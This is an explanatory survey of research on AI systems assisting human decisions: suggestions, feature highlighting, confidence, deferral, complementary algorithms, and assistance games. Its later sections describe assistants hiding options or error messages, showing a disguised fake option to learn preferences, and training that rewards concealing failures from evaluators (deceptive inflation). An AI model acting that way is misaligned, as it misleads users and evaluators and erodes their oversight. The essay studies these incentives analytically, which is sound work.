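A series of correct suggestions can leave someone worse off than no help. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example in which a user acting alone takes a safe path worth 0.5. A risky path leads to a choice between an action worth 1 and one worth −1, which the user would make at random. The best plan is to take the risky path and then the action worth 1. But suggesting this plan helps only if the user accepts each suggestion more than half the time.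 If they accept only 40% of the time, their average reward falls to 0.46. When Dieckow and Murena made simulated users less receptive over time, their program learned to save its suggestions for the most critical decisions.

### Facts in place of verdicts

The machine can also point out facts and let the person decide what they mean. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study programs that select a few details from a long file, such as a job application. The person can check these details, whereas a language model's summary may contain errors.

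The effect depends on how people interpret the selection. A *naive* reader takes the highlighted facts at face value and fills in the rest with their best guess. A *sophisticated* reader also considers why the program chose those facts. If a program that highlights a house's most serious defects mentions only a worn carpet, a sophisticated reader will conclude that the roof is probably sound.

A program designed for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones, because part of its message is in which facts it shows, and naive readers miss that part. Finding the best selection for sophisticated readers can also take too much computation to be practical. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers, since a sophisticated reader will do at least as well as a naive one with the same selection.

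Showing a naive reader more facts can make their estimate worse. Suppose a house has an extra bathroom that raises its value by 30,000 and a damp basement that lowers it by the same amount. If the program can show only one of these facts, showing either would make the reader's estimate wrong by 30,000, while showing neither would leave it correct.

Guo and Spiess tested their approach on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, using modelled readers instead of real people. Choosing ten facts separately for each home reduced the loss by more than half compared with showing the same ten facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. But if a reader's beliefs are correct, no selection from those 43 facts can beat showing them all, unless the selection depends on the price. So this result may not apply to a program that doesn't know the right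 answer.

#### Training a model to find what people miss

The most useful facts are those that a person or an earlier recommendation has not taken into account. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a language model to report them. The model receives an existing recommendation, such as a program's prediction from an X-ray, and a text, such as a radiologist's report. Training has three steps:

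1. A language model lists the findings in past texts, and a statistical model estimates what each one adds to the recommendation.
2. For each past case, the researchers identify the smallest set of findings that most improves on the recommendation, and train the model to report it.
3. Further training rewards the model for findings that improve the decision, but only if they are really in the text.

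Guo and colleagues tested this with 232 people, who judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. The right answer was the majority view of a large group of annotators. Participants always saw the conversation and the verdict of one demographic group. Their accuracy was 49.8% with no further help and 60.9% with the model's findings. Another model's direct prediction contained at least as much information about the answer, but people who saw it were right only 48.2% of the time. Since all participants could read the conversation, the findings must have helped those who saw them notice or interpret evidence they already had.

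The method may miss rare but decisive facts. Two physicians who reviewed its findings on heart patients mostly agreed with them, but one noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart problems. The training also discards findings that are too rare to estimate their effect reliably, so the model might never mention a broken leg.

### Confidence that a person can use

A machine's confidence can be calibrated without helping a person decide when to trust it. For example, a machine that is right 80% of the time is calibrated if it states 80% confidence in every answer. UC Irvine's *Beyond Accuracy* uses the term *metacognitive sensitivity* for how well a machine's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. A less accurate machine can lead to better decisions if its metacognitive sensitivity is higher.

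For example, suppose a person is right 70% of the time. With a machine that is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, the best they can do is follow it and be right 80% of the time. A second machine is right only 75% of the time, but in half of the cases it is 100% confident and always right, and in the rest it is no better than a coin toss. A person who follows it when it is 100% confident and otherwise uses their own judgement will be right 85% of the time.

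The machine's confidence also has to fit the person's own. Suppose a doctor and a program each put the probability of illness at either 60% or 80%, and treatment is worthwhile above 75%. The four combinations are equally common, and the table shows how many patients are ill in each.

| | Program says 60% | Program says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor says 60% | 30% ill | 90% ill |
| Doctor says 80% | 90% ill | 70% ill |

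In one example, a doctor and a program are both calibrated, but when the doctor is 80% confident, she should treat the patient if the program gives 60% and not if it gives 80%. Someone who sensibly gives more weight to higher confidence would never do this. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that learning is faster when higher confidence from the person or the machine never makes the answer less likely to be yes. They call this condition *alignment*, and the example violates it. They also cite experiments in which people made better decisions when their confidence and the machine's were more closely aligned. To check for alignment, designers need records of people's confidence as well as the machine's predictions and the outcomes.

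### Handing over whole cases

In the simplest form of delegation, the machine hands the person every case in which its confidence is low, even if the person would do worse. *Learned deferral* also takes the person's ability into account. The designers use past cases to estimate how often the machine and the person are right on each kind of case, then assign each kind to whichever is right more often. If the machine is right on 60% of a difficult group of cases and the person on 55%, the machine should keep them.

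Deferral spares people from judging the machine's advice, but it wastes information. In the earlier disease example, where it took two independent flags to justify treatment, assigning each patient to either the doctor or the program would leave every patient untreated. Deferral works best when one side is clearly better at certain kinds of case and the other has little to add.

### When each side has private information

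McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested what kind of advice is best when the person and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. They asked 1,083 people to decide which of 25 fictional applicants to hire. Only the person knew which role each applicant wanted, and only the algorithm knew the applicant's personality type. Together, these facts determined whether an applicant was good. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Making the best use of either fact alone would give the correct decision 76% of the time.

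An algorithm built to make the best decisions alone would hire type E applicants, because at least half of them were good. But people could recognise the engineers among them as good without help, and most of the others were bad. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore designed a *complementary* algorithm that ignored engineers when forming its recommendations, so it advised against hiring type E applicants. They also tested versions of both algorithms that made no recommendation where the person was likely to decide better alone.

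| Algorithm's recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best for all applicants, sometimes silent | 78.8% |
| Best for non-engineers | 81.6% |
| Best for non-engineers, sometimes silent | 80.1% |

The complementary algorithm would make worse decisions alone because it would reject good engineers, but its advice helped people more. They overruled it about a quarter of the time and still achieved synergy. The third row uses the same division of cases as deferral, except that people could overrule the algorithm. They did better than if they had always followed its recommendations. With the version in the last row, an ideal reasoner would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions, but people made about five. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that its rules may have been too complicated.

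This kind of advice relies on people to recognise when their own information is decisive. That was easy in the game, where people were told that every engineer was good and how the algorithm worked. Bail judges have no such guide, and most do badly when they overrule algorithms. When people cannot tell how much their information matters, facts may be more useful than a verdict, because people can check whether a fact is new to them and whether it changes the meaning of what they already know.

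Narrowed options and deferral prevent bad overrides but also block good ones. Tuning them on average results does not solve this problem. Suppose a stricter limit improves each of 199 ordinary decisions by 1 point, but loses 100 points in one case where the person knows something decisive. The stricter limit still gains 99 points in total over the 200 decisions, so tuning will favor it. Letting the person reopen the excluded options could avoid the loss, but only if they can tell when to do so.

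## Could a helpful assistant have reason to hide information from the person?

In the firefighting game, the program greyed out some burning squares, but players could still see them. A program could instead hide options or facts, which is an obvious danger if its goals differ from the person's. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person can sometimes do best by hiding information.

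### A shared goal and two partial views

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what she values, so the assistant has to infer it from what she does. In a *partially observable assistance game*, each also sees only part of the state, and either may see things the other misses. The game is like a POMDP with two decision-makers, where each one's actions can change the state and what the other observes. A pair of policies is *optimal* if no other pair earns a higher average reward.

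An assistant's action *interferes with observations* if another available action would have had the same effect on the state and the reward but given the person a more informative observation. Observation A is more informative than observation B if someone could produce B from A by deleting details or adding random noise, without knowing the state. For example, a complete train timetable is more informative than one with every second train removed.

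A helpful assistant often has no reason to hide information. Suppose it is installing CUDA, software that lets programs use a graphics processor, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. If the assistant leaves error messages off, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she should not run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns them on, she can tell whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, for an average of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person observes if she also acts optimally.

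### Hiding options to pass on knowledge

In the next example, the person looks at a list of available CUDA versions. Only the assistant knows which versions work with her other software. It cannot send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose four versions are available and only one is compatible. With the full list, she has a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly. If the assistant hides every incompatible version, she always succeeds.

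Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves hiding versions, so a better decision-maker would not remove the incentive to hide them. A communication channel from the assistant to the person would remove it, because the assistant could send her its information and leave the list unchanged. Letting her send messages to the assistant would make no difference, because she has no information that would help it. Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to persist even in systems that can send text, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

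### Does this contradict the value of information?

The person does better with a shorter list because what the assistant removes depends on something she does not know. If she knows that it hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer that every version she sees is compatible, which she could not have worked out from the full list. This is consistent with the fact that being given more information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner who acts alone, because here she learns from what the assistant leaves out.

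Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects would be more informative to a person who knew which policy the assistant was following. Hiding the incompatible versions interferes at the level of single actions but not of the policy, while hiding versions at random would interfere at both levels. The policy definition also covers omissions. If an assistant knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in front of the person would change only what she knows, so not trying it counts as interference.

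Every partially observable assistance game provably has an optimal pair of policies, one for the assistant and one for the person, without interference at the policy level. A person who receives a more informative observation can always use it to simulate the less informative one and act on that instead. The extra information therefore cannot lower the best achievable reward, as is also true for a person acting alone.

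*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result for a game in which an assistant can act, switch itself off or wait for the person's approval. It relies on a theorem from *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010). When the two sides share the same interests, giving either side more information never lowers the best achievable reward, as long as noise that carries one side's observation to the other doesn't count as reducing information. For example, a fault that replaced the person's thermometer reading with the assistant's more accurate one would leave her better informed. The guarantee doesn't hold in general when players' interests conflict, although *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games in which more information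 benefits everyone.

The guarantee also requires the person to consider why the assistant acted as it did. Suppose a program asks a doctor to approve a drug only if the program has seen a genetic test that rules out a dangerous reaction. If the doctor learns that such reactions run in the patient's family, and doesn't consider that the request means the test ruled one out, she may refuse a safe drug that she would otherwise have approved. Garber and colleagues prove that extra information can lower the reward when people ignore what the assistant's behaviour implies. They also show that giving a person more information can make the assistant defer to them less often, even when the person reasons perfectly.

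### Disguising a choice to learn what the person wants

A second incentive arises when the assistant needs to learn the person's preferences. In the example, she chooses between two computers for a job, both with ordinary processors, one made by Intel and one by AMD. Later, the assistant must choose for her between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors, without knowing which type she prefers. Getting her preferred brand now is worth 1, and getting her preferred type later is worth 10.

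Suppose every preference is equally likely. If she sees the real options, she picks her preferred brand, and the assistant learns nothing about which type she prefers. Its later choice is right only half the time, so the average total is 6. But the assistant can make one computer look as if it has graphics processors. Her choice then reveals which type she prefers, so the later choice is always right. She gets her preferred brand only half the time, but the average total rises to 10.5. This is interference at the policy level too, because the disguise gives her no new information.

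The assistant would not need to fool a person who played optimally. The two could agree that she will choose the first computer if she prefers graphics processors and the second if she does not, whatever the brands. This also earns 10.5, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible, because she would have to ignore her real preference between the two computers to send a coded message. Such signals are easier to imagine when she gives up nothing by sending them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which a person can reveal her goal in one step by choosing among actions that would do the task equally well.

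If the person always picks what she likes best at that moment, the assistant loses its incentive to hide information only when she can tell it her preferences. Telling it also raises the total to 11, because she gets both her preferred brand and her preferred type. Letting the assistant send her messages is not enough. In games where the assistant also has private information, communication in both directions may be necessary.

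Emmons and colleagues argue that asking is reasonable for a single decision but would become a burden before every one. In this example, the disguise is better than a question only if answering lowers the reward by more than 0.5. The reward also doesn't include honesty. If she would mind being shown a fake option, counting that in the reward could reverse the result.

### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

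The third incentive can arise even when neither the person nor the assistant has private information. For example, the person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives both values, or a summary that identifies the better setting without giving its value.

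She chooses by the same formula as the noisy rational adviser described earlier, with β in place of λ, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β equal to 1, the results are:

| What she reads | Expected value of the better setting | Chance that she chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% |

The average reward is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. Someone who reads the manual makes more mistakes when she sees that little is at stake. With the summary, she can't tell when little is at stake, so she is fairly careful every time. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but in their calculation the person understands both documents perfectly. If length did cause mistakes, the case for the summary would be stronger.

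A communication channel would not help, because neither the assistant nor the person has private information to share. If the person made perfect decisions, the assistant would have no incentive to hide information, since she would get 4 on average with either document. But a modest improvement in her decisions can create that incentive. When β is 0.1, she chooses almost at random and does better with the manual, getting 2.60 compared with 2.39 with the summary, because knowing when a lot is at stake is worth more to her. As β rises to 1, the summary becomes the better choice.

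### How much should the assistant hide?

Hiding an option can also keep the person from using information that only she has. Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off with five products, each worth the sum of two ratings drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees one rating for each product, and the assistant sees the other for some or all of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the person chooses noisily among the rest, using only the ratings she can see.

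When the assistant knew two ratings and the person chose almost at random, hiding four products worked best, which in effect made the choice for her. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products wasted more of her information. The more ratings the assistant knew, the more reason it had to hide products. When it knew none, each product it hid made the result worse.

The extreme cases are easy to calculate from the rules. In the table, a reliable person always chooses the product with the highest rating she can see.

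| Products hidden | Assistant knows no ratings, person reliable | Assistant knows all five, person reliable | Assistant knows all five, person chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

With a reliable person, a well-informed assistant should hide two or three products. If it could tell her its ratings instead, she could choose the product with the highest total and get 1.48 on average. Hiding products brings a little over half the improvement that sharing the ratings would.

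### Hiding information for other reasons

A system may also hide information because its training rewarded it for making a good impression. Developers often train language models on human feedback, by having people compare outputs and rewarding the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when these people see only part of what the system did. If the system hides the error message from a failed installation, an evaluator may assume that the installation worked and rate the system higher. Training then rewards the system for hiding errors, the opposite of what the helpful assistant did when it switched error messages on.

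Lang and colleagues define two resulting faults: *deceptive inflation*, making results look better than they are, and *overjustification*, sacrificing some real value to make a good impression. They prove that if the state completely determines what evaluators see and this training leads a system away from the best policy, the system must show at least one of these faults.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts behaviour as deceptive if it creates false beliefs that lead people to act in the system's interest, whether or not the system intends this. Emmons and colleagues call hiding information "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs, which leaves her less certain but not systematically wrong. This defence is weaker for someone who assumes the shortened CUDA list is complete. She installs the right version but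 wrongly believes the hidden ones are unavailable, which could mislead her later.

A difference between the system's goal and the person's also limits what she can learn, even if she knows the system's policy. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, consider a person who tries to guess a series of yes-or-no facts correctly and a system whose goal is to get her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the system chooses its signals to serve that goal, she can expect at most 1.5 times as many correct guesses as she would make with no signals. If the facts are independent of one another, the signals don't increase her expected number of correct guesses.

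A user who notices that information is missing may not be able to tell which kind of system she is dealing with. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. In the CUDA example, this would not make a helpful assistant any less helpful, because a user who knew why a version was missing would have no reason to restore it.

### What if nobody plays optimally?

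Most of these results concern optimal pairs of policies or an assistant's best response to a known kind of person. Finding an optimal pair is extremely hard in general, and there may be several, in which case the person and the assistant must settle on the same one. If both shared all their private information, the game would become an ordinary POMDP, which is easier to solve. Real assistants will usually fall short of the optimum and may interfere more or less than the theory predicts.

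Researchers have made some progress on finding good policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient methods for both sides to learn nearly optimal policies in a repeated game where the assistant responds to the person's action. *AssistanceZero* (2025) instead trains an assistant to work with a fixed model of a person, in a much larger game. A standard training method produced an assistant that gave the simulated person no help, so the researchers adapted AlphaZero, a program that combines learning with search.

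Emmons and colleagues did not test their theory on people. Their simulation also assumes that the person never wonders why a product is missing, but a real person might look for it elsewhere or stop trusting the assistant.
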